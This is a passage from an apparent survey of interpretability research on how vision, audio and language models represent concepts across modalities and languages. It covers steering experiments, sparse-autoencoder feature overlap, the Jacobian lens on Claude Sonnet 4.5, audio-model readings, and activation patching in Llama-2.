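To find out whether the model uses such directions, Rajaram and colleagues steered it with the difference between the average image-token states for two classes of picture, such as pizza and hay. They added this difference at all image positions and asked the model about the picture. A language model rated the answers for coherence and for how far they moved towards the new class, and its ratings agreed well with human judgements. Steering worked, and it often preserved other parts of the scene. When a picture of hay bales was steered towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which kept the scene outdoors. Two lions steered towards "backpack" became two people in lion costumes and then, with stronger steering, two people wearing backpacks.

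Steering vectors made from words worked no better than random ones. One kind was the difference between the two class names in the unembedding, and the other was the difference between the names' hidden states at the steered layer. Neither moved the descriptions towards the new class.

The proposed explanation is that text-like features become common at the image positions only in later layers, when changing them has little effect. Steering was most effective in early layers and weakened in later ones. Setting every image token to zero in an early layer ruined the model's descriptions, but doing so after layer 12 barely affected their coherence. By then, the model seems to have copied the necessary image information to the text positions.

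The zeroing test alone doesn't prove that all the visual information has moved, because a description can be coherent and still be wrong about the picture. The decline in steering is further evidence that it has moved, so much of the overlap in layers 16 to 24 may have little influence on the answer. A count of shared features at image positions also misses visual information that has already reached the text.

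This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who used unembedding vectors to change the colours that Chameleon reported. However, Chameleon was trained on images and text together from the start, whereas LLaVA-NeXT connects two existing models. Changing the colour of part of a picture is also a smaller change than replacing an entire object, and colour words may match visual directions better than the names of animals or tools do.

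### Shared features in LLaVA's answers

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked for overlap between image and text features at the text positions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of LLaVA 1.5 while the model captioned pictures. Then they asked the model questions such as "What is a clock?" without a picture, and separately had it describe a photo of a clock without telling it what the object was. For nearly all the classes they examined, the most active 1% of features in the two cases overlapped considerably.

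The features for the photo came from the model's written response, not from the image tokens. Both sides of the comparison were therefore text about a clock, and the response to the photo may well contain the word "clock". The overlap shows that the model can describe an object from a photo with many of the features it uses to define the object, but not that the image patches have those features. Some of the overlap may also come from features the model uses to describe any object, which a comparison between a clock and a whale would reveal. Olson and colleagues call these experiments exploratory and the result qualitative.

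In a smaller test on image patches, Olson and colleagues compared an SAE on the projector's output with one on layer 6. The same main regions of the image activated features in both, but more patches did so at layer 6. This suggests that visual information stays in the same positions through the early layers, which agrees with the steering results from LLaVA-NeXT.

### Pugs and umpires in Qwen2.5-VL

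The sorting by hand covered only 125 features. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) automated the sorting for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. One model described the image patches that activated a feature. Another separately summarised these descriptions and the text that activated the feature, then compared the two summaries.

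Here a feature counted as multimodal if it had a clear theme in both pictures and text, even if the themes differed. The themes matched in only 29 to 33% of these features, and the last column of the table includes only those. All values in the table are percentages of the features with at least one clear theme.

| Layer | Theme in both | Images only | Text only | Matching theme in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
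| 5 | 77 | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| 10 | 77 | 19 | 5 | 25 |
| 15 | 68 | 27 | 5 | 22 |
| 20 | 66 | 27 | 7 | 20 |

The difference between the second column and the last shows that a measure of overlap can mislead if it ignores meaning. One feature was active on pictures of dogs in many settings and on words such as "dog" and "puppy". Another was active on pictures of pugs but on the word "umpire" in text. A test that checked only whether a feature responds to both images and text would count both features as shared.

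The automatic comparison can also miss a match. For one feature, the summary of the pictures described a tall, ornate clock tower with a pointed spire, while the summary of the text was "Big Ben". These could be the same concept, but a strict comparison might treat them as different.

In "Line of Sight", matching features became more common with depth in LLaVA-NeXT, but Liao and colleagues found no such increase. The two studies used different models and dictionaries. Liao and colleagues allowed 256 active features per token, compared with an average of five in the LLaVA-NeXT dictionaries, so their SAEs could include far more weak and secondary features. They also used a language model as the judge instead of people. It is therefore not yet established that the increase holds for vision-language models in general.

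Liao and colleagues mainly wanted to improve the dictionaries. An ordinary SAE treats each patch separately, and a feature for a park bench may also be active on the grass. They grouped patches that attend to each other and lie close together, then penalised features that were active in several groups and encouraged the SAE to use the same few features within each group. In layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's patches and the best-matching group rose from 0.52 to 0.59.

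These penalties applied only to pictures, but they also made the text side of multimodal features more coherent. The share of multimodal features with matching themes rose in every layer, including from 32% to 35% in layer 15. However, the share of all layer 15 features that had themes in both pictures and text fell from 68% to 40%, so features with matching themes fell from 22% to 14% of the total. Their share of the total rose only in layer 5, and only slightly.

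### Baseball in two directions

All these counts assume that if a model represents a concept the same way for pictures and text, one dictionary entry will capture both. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They studied CLIP and three similar systems, which have one encoder for pictures and another for text. Training brings the final vectors for a picture and its caption close together in a joint embedding space.

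Suppose that a picture and its caption contain the same concepts with the same strengths $z_i$. The vectors for the picture and the caption are then

$$x = \sum_i z_i \phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i \psi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ in pictures and $\psi_i$ its direction in text. Earlier methods for aligning the two assumed that these directions were equal. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained one SAE on pictures and another on captions. They looked for pairs of features that tended to be active on the same picture–caption pairs, and measured the cosine distance between their directions, which is one minus the cosine of the angle.

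One such pair stood for baseball. The two features had a correlation of 0.67, but the distance between their directions was 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. For a pair that stood for policemen, the distance was 0.50, or 60 degrees. In all four systems, more strongly correlated pairs tended to be closer in direction, but even pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8 did not cluster near a distance of zero.

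Unrelated directions would usually have a distance of about 1, so the two baseball features are clearly related. One may represent players on a field and the other any mention of baseball, which would make them strongly correlated but slightly different in meaning. Part of the distance may also come from the method, since two SAEs can learn somewhat different directions even from similar data. Comparing dictionaries trained on two halves of the pictures would show how much of the distance comes from such differences between SAEs.

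### Why an SAE separates them

Each entry in a dictionary has only one direction. Let $\phi$ and $\psi$ be the picture and text directions for baseball, both of length 1, and let $\rho = \phi \cdot \psi = 0.58$ be the cosine between them. If a single entry has to serve both equally well, its best direction lies halfway between them:

$$w = \frac{\phi + \psi}{\lVert \phi + \psi \rVert}, \qquad 1 - (w \cdot \phi)^2 = \frac{1 - \rho}{2} = 0.21$$

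The second expression is the share of the squared length that the reconstruction loses, so the shared entry misses 21% of the baseball part of every picture and caption. With separate entries for $\phi$ and $\psi$, the SAE loses nothing. It needs one more dictionary entry but doesn't have to activate more features, because a picture activates one entry and a caption activates the other.

Lee and colleagues prove that if the concepts are sufficiently rare and the dictionary has at least twice as many entries as there are concepts, using separate entries for the same concept in pictures and in text gives the best reconstruction. This separation is called the modality split. The proof uses a simplified SAE that activates only one feature at a time. In the "fleur" example, splitting a concept by language left the reconstruction unchanged and only reduced the penalty on activations, whereas the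 modality split improves the reconstruction itself.

A smaller dictionary has to combine some directions, but it combines those that are close together, whatever they mean. It could combine the image direction for baseball with the text direction for baseball or with the image direction for another sport. Limiting the size of a dictionary therefore does not reliably produce shared features.

### The price of forcing them together

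Some methods reward an SAE for using the same entries for a picture and its caption. One of them subtracts a bonus of $\lambda$ times the product of the two activations from the loss. For a single concept, separate entries have no reconstruction error but earn no bonus. A shared entry has a total error proportional to $1 - \rho$ and a bonus proportional to $\lambda(1 + \rho)/2$. Sharing is therefore better only if

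$$\lambda > \frac{2(1 - \rho)}{1 + \rho}$$

For baseball, this threshold is about 0.53. Above it, the SAE switches to the halfway direction and loses the 21%. Lee and colleagues found a similar threshold for a method that penalises the number of entries a pair uses, but if that penalty is too strong, the best solution is not to represent the concept at all.

Their alternative, which doesn't change the directions, is to train separate SAEs for pictures and text, then renumber the text features so that each has the same number as the picture feature it most often accompanies. The table compares the methods on CLIP, with the same total number of parameters. Retrieval is the percentage of pictures for which the correct caption ranked first.

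| Method | Reconstruction error | Retrieval | Classifying pictures by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One SAE with the bonus | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| One SAE with the penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, renumbered | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Only the penalty made reconstruction clearly worse, and it also gave the best classification. The bonus barely worsened reconstruction, but it didn't improve alignment either. The clearest result is in the last two rows, where renumbering the features raises retrieval from zero to 16% without changing any directions. The image and text features therefore already had corresponding meanings before renumbering, which a simple count of shared entries would have missed.

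### One geometry, two descriptions

The baseball directions can also be written as a common part and a difference:

$$\phi = 0.89\,w + 0.46\,u, \qquad \psi = 0.89\,w - 0.46\,u$$

where $u$ is at right angles to $w$. A dictionary with entries for $w$, $u$ and $-u$ can reproduce both vectors exactly and has a shared feature for baseball. Its disadvantage is that every input needs two active entries instead of one. If $u$ were the same for all concepts, this dictionary would still be economical, as with separate features for concepts and languages. If $u$ is different for every concept, separate entries for pictures and text are cheaper. The modality split is therefore compatible with a large common component.

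The design of the SAE can influence which description it finds. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, used an encoder that works step by step. It selects the entry that best matches the vector, subtracts that entry's contribution and searches for the best match to what remains. For each feature, they compared its average activation $a$ on pictures and on text:

$$\text{modality score} = \frac{a_{\text{image}}}{a_{\text{image}} + a_{\text{text}}}$$

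A score of 1 means that the feature is active only on pictures, 0 only on text, and 0.5 equally on both. Most features that ordinary SAEs found in CLIP embeddings scored near 0 or 1, while the step-by-step encoder found many with scores in between. Costa and colleagues suggest that the encoder first removes what is specific to pictures or text, then finds what they share in the remainder. But the score doesn't measure whether the pictures and text have the same meaning, so the feature for pugs and umpires could also score 0.5.

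### From CLIP to the middle layers

Lee and colleagues measured the final vectors for whole pictures and captions in CLIP-type systems, and left models such as LLaVA to future work. In LLaVA's language model, by contrast, individual image patches and words pass through the same layers, and training doesn't explicitly reward similarity between them. We therefore cannot assume that the distance of 0.42 also holds at layer 16 of LLaVA.

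The argument about dictionaries also applies here, because it depends only on the angle between two directions. If pictures and text have different directions for a concept in a middle layer, training a large enough SAE will again favor separate entries for them. If the directions move closer together with depth, a shared entry loses less. At a cosine of 0.9, an entry halfway between them would lose only 5% of each direction's squared length. This could explain why Rajaram and colleagues found more multimodal features in later layers, but nobody has yet measured these angles layer by layer.

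A dictionary trained on text can also make image and text directions look more alike than they are. With a cosine of 0.58 between the two directions for baseball, a picture of baseball would still activate the text direction at 58% of full strength. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's activity on photos is therefore evidence that the image and text directions share a component, but they may not be identical. The same applies to features that respond to eyes in both ASCII art and prose.

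The best available evidence on the angles between image and text features in middle layers is indirect. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b and trained only a linear projector between them. The language model was unchanged, so they could apply existing feature dictionaries trained only on text. If image tokens use the same directions as text, these dictionaries should reconstruct them accurately with few features.

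Reconstruction error and the number of active features were high in early layers, then fell and settled at around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues also took the three strongest features for each picture, excluding very common ones, and had a language model check whether any feature's description matched something in the picture. Matches became much more frequent in the same layers where error fell. Image tokens in this model therefore seem to have moved close to text directions about two thirds of the way through. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the encoder's output fits the early layers of a language model poorly.

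### When image tokens become readable as words

An earlier paper, *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024), reported that image and text tokens have very different representations inside a language model, but that their similarity increases in the middle layers and is highest in deep ones. Logit lens results are similar. In one example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), image patches showing a plate decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onwards. The patches come before the question in the sequence, so their representations cannot depend on it.

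Krojer and colleagues argue that such methods compare image tokens with the wrong representations of words. They compared each image token with hidden states of words in context rather than with the rows of the unembedding. They ran nearly three million short picture descriptions through each language model and stored hidden states from eight layers. For each image token, they found the five nearest stored states, from any layer. A patch of a clock tower might be nearest to "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

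GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the patch. Across 15 vision-language models, at least one did for 68% of image tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a comparison with the input embeddings. Words also counted if they were only loosely related or described something elsewhere in the picture, but this generous criterion applied to all three methods, so it doesn't explain the large difference between them.

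Pictures of text show one reason the logit lens does badly. On a patch showing the word "couch", the new method gave "couch" and the logit lens gave "potato". The logit lens uses the unembedding, which is meant to predict the next word, so it gave a word that follows "couch" instead of decoding the content of the patch.

Readability doesn't seem to require an image encoder that has learned from text, either. Krojer and colleagues also used DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and most of its image tokens were still readable. However, the projector did learn from captions, and the models with DINOv2 wrote worse captions than those with the other encoders. Among released models, the share of readable image tokens ranged from 86% in Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% in two models with more than 30 billion parameters.

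The most surprising result was that image tokens that had only just entered the language model were usually closest to text representations from layers 8 to 16, not from the first layers. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. The reason may be that the image encoder has already extracted much of what a patch shows, whereas a word enters the language model without context, which the early layers then add.

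This offers another explanation for the poor fit that Venhoff and colleagues found in early layers. A dictionary for layer 5 is trained on text activations from layer 5. If an image token at that depth already resembles text from layer 12, the dictionary will reconstruct it badly, even though the token has a meaning that the language model can represent. The fit would then improve in later layers, as text tokens reach the stage at which the image tokens began. However, the fit in Gemma settled only at layer 18, so the depths don't match exactly, and the two studies used different models.

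The leap might also help explain why text vectors failed to steer LLaVA-NeXT. Rajaram and colleagues took these vectors either from the unembedding or from the same layer as the image tokens. For image tokens in layer 8, a vector from text in layer 16 might work better, and it would reach them while the model was still using the picture. Krojer and colleagues found the leap in the six released models they tested, including two from the LLaVA family, but they did not test whether the readable words affect a model's answers.

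## Concepts readable as words in Claude and in an audio model

Krojer and colleagues could read many more image tokens as words once they stopped using the logit lens. The choice of lens also matters for text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). It ranks words by how strongly a hidden state pushes the model towards writing them, next or later in the text. They applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

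### The Jacobian lens

Later layers change what each direction represents, so the logit lens often gives nonsense when applied to earlier layers. The Jacobian lens estimates this change and corrects for it.

If one number in a hidden state changes slightly, every number in the final hidden states can change too, both at that position and at all later ones. The table of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian. It differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 text sequences and over pairs of positions:

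$$J_j = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\, i,\, i' \ge i}\left[\frac{\partial h_{i'}^{(m)}}{\partial h_i^{(j)}}\right]$$

Here $i$ and $i'$ are token positions, $j$ is a layer and $m$ is the last layer. The lens multiplies a hidden state by this matrix before it applies the unembedding:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h^{(j)}) = \text{softmax}\left(U\, \text{norm}(J_j h^{(j)})\right)$$

Without $J_j$, this is the logit lens. Averaging keeps the effects a direction has in most contexts and reduces those specific to one prompt. The average includes later positions, so a concept can also score highly where its name could not be the next word.

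*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 under the Jacobian lens and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared only after layer 26 under the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, which learns to match the model's final prediction, tends to skip intermediate steps. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red", while the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the model. Bayazit and colleagues found much more English in the middle layers with the raw lens than with the tuned lens, and could not resolve the disagreement. The tuned lens can miss English intermediate steps just as it missed "Mars", so its results are weak evidence that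 there were none. Bayazit and colleagues could still be right that the raw lens exaggerates the amount of English.

The Jacobian lens does not answer every objection to the logit lens. It measures how the output responds to changes in the hidden state, so it misses anything that later layers add regardless of that state. If later layers always make Japanese output more likely, as they might in Swallow, the middle layers will still look more English than they are. Using a single average Jacobian for each layer is also crude. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant that sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately for each. The Jacobian lens could still help with BLOOM, where the evidence that the middle layers favour no language rests on unreliable logit-lens readings.

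### From noise to concepts to output words

Gurnee and colleagues number Sonnet 4.5's layers by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100. The readings are mostly noise up to about layer 38 and usually coherent from there to layer 92, after which they turn into predictions of the next token.

One of their examples shows the last two stages. They told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about an old painting that hung "crookedly" on a wall. Partway through "crookedly", the readings included "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagery", and "orange" ranked first in a range of layers. In the final layers, the readings changed to "edly", the rest of the word. Across many texts, the top-ranked word in the middle band also tended to stay the same from one position to the next, as expected if it describes a topic rather than the current token.

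To check whether the start of the band was an artifact of the lens, the researchers ran a test without it. They blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the hidden state shifted in proportion to the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched sharply between them, so something in the model's own processing changes at this depth. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether earlier layers also hold such concepts in a form the lens cannot decode.

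The readings in the middle band can be abstract. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), "ERROR" appeared when the model read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out. When it read a protein as a bare sequence of letters, the readings gave the protein's biological function. The lens also identified a face in another prompt. The logit lens, by contrast, produced mostly noise for the protein and the face.

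The face was drawn with text characters, although the paper's introduction calls it an image. All three inputs were therefore text, like the eyes in ASCII art and SVG code, so they don't test whether the lens works on what an image encoder passes to the model. The three examples were also selected, and the paper gives no success rates.

Gurnee and colleagues linked these readings to shared features by applying the lens to the directions of sparse autoencoder features. They found one feature whose nearest words were forms of "limit" in several languages, including "lím". It was active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model was not about to write "limit". At most about 15% of a layer's features pointed this clearly towards a few words without simply predicting the next token. Many of the others handled syntax or bookkeeping, such as the first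 digit of a page range in a citation.

### "Big" behind a Chinese answer

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the antonym question with Sonnet 4.5, asking in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). In the middle layers, the lens gave "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer 大.

They then tested whether the English words mattered. In each layer, every token $t$ has its own direction $v_t$, the row of $U J_j$ for that token. To exchange two words $s$ and $t$, the researchers calculated how much of each direction the hidden state contained, $c_s$ and $c_t$, and swapped the amounts:

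$$h \leftarrow h + (c_t - c_s)\, v_s + (c_s - c_t)\, v_t$$

If a state contains 3 units of "big" and 0.2 of "long", the swap removes 2.8 units of "big" and adds 2.8 of "long". The part of the state at right angles to both directions stays the same.

Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). "Long" is not the opposite of "small", so the model presumably just expressed the new concept in Chinese without checking it against the question.

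The researchers take this as a sign that the model "in some sense" thinks in English. The swap shows that directions labelled with English words can control a Chinese answer. But "big" and 大 may have much the same direction in the middle layers, in which case we can infer little about the concept from its English label. Repeating the swap with the directions for 大 and 长 would help. If those worked just as well, the concept would be shared without being especially English.

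### Spanish swapped for French

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They gave the model different tasks with each passage and, at the tokens of the question, swapped the concept of the passage's language for another, such as "Spanish" for "French".

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
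| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. Across all eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in every task, so the readings alone could not show which tasks depended on it.

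The model therefore seems to hold information about a passage's language in at least two forms. One is the concept that the passage is Spanish, which the model can name or use to look up an author. The other keeps the output in Spanish. The swap changed only the first. The concept can still determine the language of a single word when the question is about that language, as with "Bonjour".

This casts doubt on Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that the word "Chinese" in the middle layers of the antonym example represents the language into which the model should translate its answer. The word might instead represent a fact about the prompt that plays no part in choosing 大 over "big". Lindsey and colleagues had switched Claude 3.5 Haiku's output language in the first few layers, where the Jacobian lens finds only noise, and Harrasse and colleagues had switched the output language of small models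 in the last layers. The output-language setting may therefore lie mostly outside what the lens can read.

The swap did not change the hidden states of the passage itself, so the model can still attend to many unchanged Spanish words when it continues the passage. It can also attend to them when it names the language, yet the swap worked there, so the two tasks do use different information. But the tasks may differ partly in which positions they use, and not only in the form of the information. Swapping the language at every token of the passage as well would separate these explanations.

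A swap can also fail because the lens has the wrong direction for a concept. In a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in questions about its properties. For example, swapping "France" for "China" should change the capital to Beijing and the continent to Asia. At normal strength, the swap gave the expected answer in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. The model may represent small numbers in a form the lens does not capture. This is less of a concern for Spanish, because the same directions that failed to change the continuation did change the other answers.

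### Single tokens and a small share of the variance

Each direction belongs to a single token, a limitation that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also emphasises. A concept whose name spans several tokens appears only in pieces, such as "phot" for photosynthesis, or not at all. This is a particular problem when comparing languages, because tokenisers such as the one Harrasse and colleagues used split Arabic words into more tokens than English ones. Arabic names for concepts are therefore less likely to have their own directions, which can make the readings look more English than the hidden states are.

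Gurnee and colleagues developed a partial remedy, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word and averaged the model's hidden states just before it. The lens found concepts with long names about as well as those with short ones, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes gave the final answer too early.

The readable words also account for little of each hidden state. In the middle band, about 25 words typically stood out from chance at any position, and together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain. The researchers use "J-space" for the set of states that can be built from a few word directions. It is not a separate part of the model, and the directions for all the words in the vocabulary may together span the whole residual stream.

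This small share has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers recorded the hidden state after the request "Tell me about" some concept, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the result into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part carried only 6 to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to swap in a different item:

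| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% |
| Word part of the concept | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% |

All the changes had the same size, so a weaker change does not explain why the remainder failed. This means that measures of overall similarity between shared representations can miss what matters most for an answer. The cosine similarity between the hidden states of two translations depends mostly on the remainder, which makes up 90% or more of each hidden state. Two translations could have very similar hidden states but different readable words, or the reverse.

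### Objections and replies

Critics have objected that the method finds words because it searches only for words. The split test partly addresses this objection, because the researchers obtained the original concept directions without the lens. But naming a sport is a verbal task, which favours representations tied to words. Images or spatial layouts might matter more in other tasks, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that their account may be incomplete.

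The readings cannot all be explained as words that the model may soon write, although that is roughly what the lens is designed to measure. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answered "6" instead of "8" after researchers swapped its internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant". Neither animal appeared in the prompt or the answer. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions. They also took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answer itself, so the direction for "spider" did not simply encode the answer "8".

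Another criticism is that the logit lens already reveals much of the same content. Gurnee and colleagues agree, and say the Jacobian lens's main advantage is in the earlier part of the middle band. This does little to weaken the older Llama-2 findings, because the English words in those findings came from layers where the logit lens works reasonably well.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team for language models, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Nanda is persuaded that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results and expects the lens to be useful but limited. The collection of invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues includes Nanda's independent replication of some findings on an open model.

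*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 open language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's direction about halfway through the layers made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates in 92 to 100% of cases. The rate was 52% in the other model, Qwen3-8B, but adding the direction at a later layer raised it to 98.7%. These results confirm that the directions promote their own words in many models, but the experiment did not test whether they carry intermediate steps, as "spider" did.

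### Reading sounds in Qwen3-Omni

Gurnee and colleagues did not test sound, but Fan, Li and colleagues looked for similar readings in Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts recordings as well as text (*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, August 2026). They used the logit lens, not the Jacobian lens. An encoder turns a recording into a series of audio tokens, which pass through 48 layers together with the tokens of the question.

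The researchers took 140 recordings of sounds and speech, each with a multiple-choice question. They kept the written question and its four answers identical and changed only the recording, using either the correct one, a different one from the same category, or silence. At the audio tokens, they checked which answer's first token ranked highest in any position and layer of a given band. These are the percentages of correct answers, adjusted so that guessing gives 25%:

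| Layers | Correct recording | Different recording | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.0 | 31.8 | 38.0 |
| Middle (17–38) | 40.0 | 32.2 | 21.8 |
| Late | 48.9 | 26.3 | 34.7 |

In the early layers, silence gave almost as many correct answers as the right recording, so the raw percentages mean little without a comparison. In the middle layers, the right recording did 18 points better than silence and 8 points better than a different recording. The comparison with a different recording is fairer, because silence produces fewer audio tokens and so gives each answer fewer chances of a high rank. That gap grew to 23 points in the late layers, so the sound is readable in the middle layers but more readable in the late ones.

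Fan and colleagues use silent runs to rule out guesses based on the printed answers, but the audio tokens come before the question, so their hidden states cannot depend on those answers. The silent runs are more useful for measuring which answer words the lens favours regardless of the sound.

In one example, the audio model received a recording and a question about which president was forced to resign. When asked to transcribe the recording, the model produced only garbled text, yet "water", "gate", "scandal" and "Nixon" all reached first place at the audio tokens. Some of those words may still have been audible in the recording. A second example, a roar, avoids this problem because it contains no words. The lens gave "lion" and the model answered correctly, but when it received its own written description of the sound instead of the audio, it answered "wolf".

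Such clear readings are not typical. With the correct recording, the median rank of the right answer was 2,297 out of 152,064 tokens, compared with 5,040 for a different recording and 26,241 for silence. Even in selected examples, only 4 to 30% of the audio tokens showed the relevant concept. SALMONN, the earlier audio model, also gave the correct labels only tiny probabilities.

### Where the model uses the sound

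To see whether the model uses these hidden states, Fan and colleagues chose ten recordings for which the model answered correctly with sound and incorrectly without it. They then copied the hidden states of the audio tokens from the run with sound into the run without it. Copying the states from the early layers restored the correct answer in all ten cases, from the middle layers in nine, and from the late layers in none.

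By the late layers, the model has evidently moved the information it uses from the audio tokens to other positions. LLaVA-NeXT showed a similar pattern with pictures. Copying the middle-layer states of the text tokens also restored nine of the ten answers, so some of the information has already moved by the middle layers.

The experiment does not show that the readable words cause the answer, because each patch copied the whole hidden state, including everything the lens cannot decode. A better test would exchange only the directions for "lion" and "wolf", as Gurnee and colleagues did for "spider" and "ant".

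### English and Chinese readings from English inputs

On recordings of music, the middle layers gave English "music", Chinese "音乐", Spanish "música", German "Musik" and Italian "musica". The concept of a president appeared in English, Chinese and Korean. The recordings and questions were in English, so the model was not simply repeating words from its input.

Fan and colleagues counted the top-ranked word at every audio token and middle layer in 948 recordings, leaving out readings that were not real words. English made up 52.6% of the words and Chinese 38.5%, and no other language exceeded 4.3%.

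The Chinese words could be frequent tokens that the logit lens ranks highly regardless of the recording. To test this, the researchers checked how often 音乐 ("music") ranked first, and found that it did so on 30% of the music recordings but only 6% of the others. Chinese words for birds were 9 to 20 times as common on birdsong as elsewhere. So at least these words depend on what the recording contains. The control covers only a few concepts, while the 38.5% includes every Chinese word that ranked first, relevant or not, so that figure does not measure the share of concepts that the model represents in Chinese.

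These results suggest that a concept lies close to its names in several languages, especially those common in the training text. They are hard to reconcile with a middle layer that works only in English. If the model first converted every sound into an English word, there would be little reason for a Chinese word to rank first so often when the whole task is in English. Qwen is a Chinese model and probably learned from a lot of Chinese as well as English. The Japanese model LLM-jp also showed both of its main languages.

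The space may still lean towards English, since English was the most common language in the readings. But counting only the top-ranked words can exaggerate small differences. If "music" and 音乐 have almost the same score, a slight change in the hidden state decides which one is counted. English speech in some of the recordings could also have influenced the readings, though the English questions cannot have, because they come after the audio. Repeating the count on the wordless sounds alone, and then on Chinese speech, would show how much of English's lead comes from the input and how much from the model.

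Fan and colleagues call their study qualitative and warn that it covers one model family and a small set of recordings, mostly of sounds. They repeated the comparison with silence on the older Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and the gap was again small in the early layers and large in the middle. They expect the Jacobian lens to find more concepts than the logit lens did. It might also change the balance between English and Chinese, because it corrects for later layers that may treat the two languages differently.

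## Moving a concept or a language from one prompt to another

A French hidden state and a Chinese one can have high cosine similarity without being interchangeable, because later layers might depend on the part that differs. Activation patching tests this directly. Researchers copy a hidden state from one prompt's run into another's, and the later layers then compute from the copied state. If a state from a German prompt makes a model write the right Chinese word, those layers must be able to use something the model computed from German. The feature swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku tested the same claim with selected groups of features, whereas copying a whole hidden state requires no feature dictionary.

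### Books and lemons in Llama-2

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching to find out where Llama-2-7B settles on an output language and where it settles on a concept. They paired translation prompts that differed in both:

| | Source prompt | Target prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | German to Italian | French to Chinese |
| Word to translate | "Buch" (book) | "citron" (lemon) |
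| Correct answer | "libro" | 柠檬 |

Each prompt begins with five solved examples and ends with an opening quotation mark where the answer belongs. The researchers copied the hidden state at this last token from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time, and let the target run finish. They then summed the probabilities of all tokens that could begin a correct answer, counting synonyms as correct. They averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts.

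Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, numbered here from 0. The most likely answer depended on the layer of the copied state:

| Layers | Answer | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone" (Italian for lemon) | the output language |
| 17–31 | "libro" | the language and the concept |

"Limone" is the wrong answer to both prompts. It appears because the copied state already sets the output language to Italian but doesn't yet contain the concept of a book. The later layers therefore take the concept of a lemon from the French prompt and express it in Italian.

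Up to layer 11, the last token seems to hold little more than a marker for where the answer goes. Replacing its state at these layers did not harm the model's output, even when the new state came from a prompt with random words in random languages, which has no right answer.

### Averaging a concept over five languages

The first experiment never produced 书, the Chinese word for "book", because the language had always moved by the time the concept did. To move the concept alone, Dumas and colleagues copied states from the last token of "Buch" to the last token of "citron". The concept is transferred to the end of the prompt over several layers, roughly 16 to 20, so they replaced the states at a chosen layer and all later ones. The model then answered 书 with high probability as long as the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier. When it began later, information about the concept "lemon"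 had already reached the end of the prompt.

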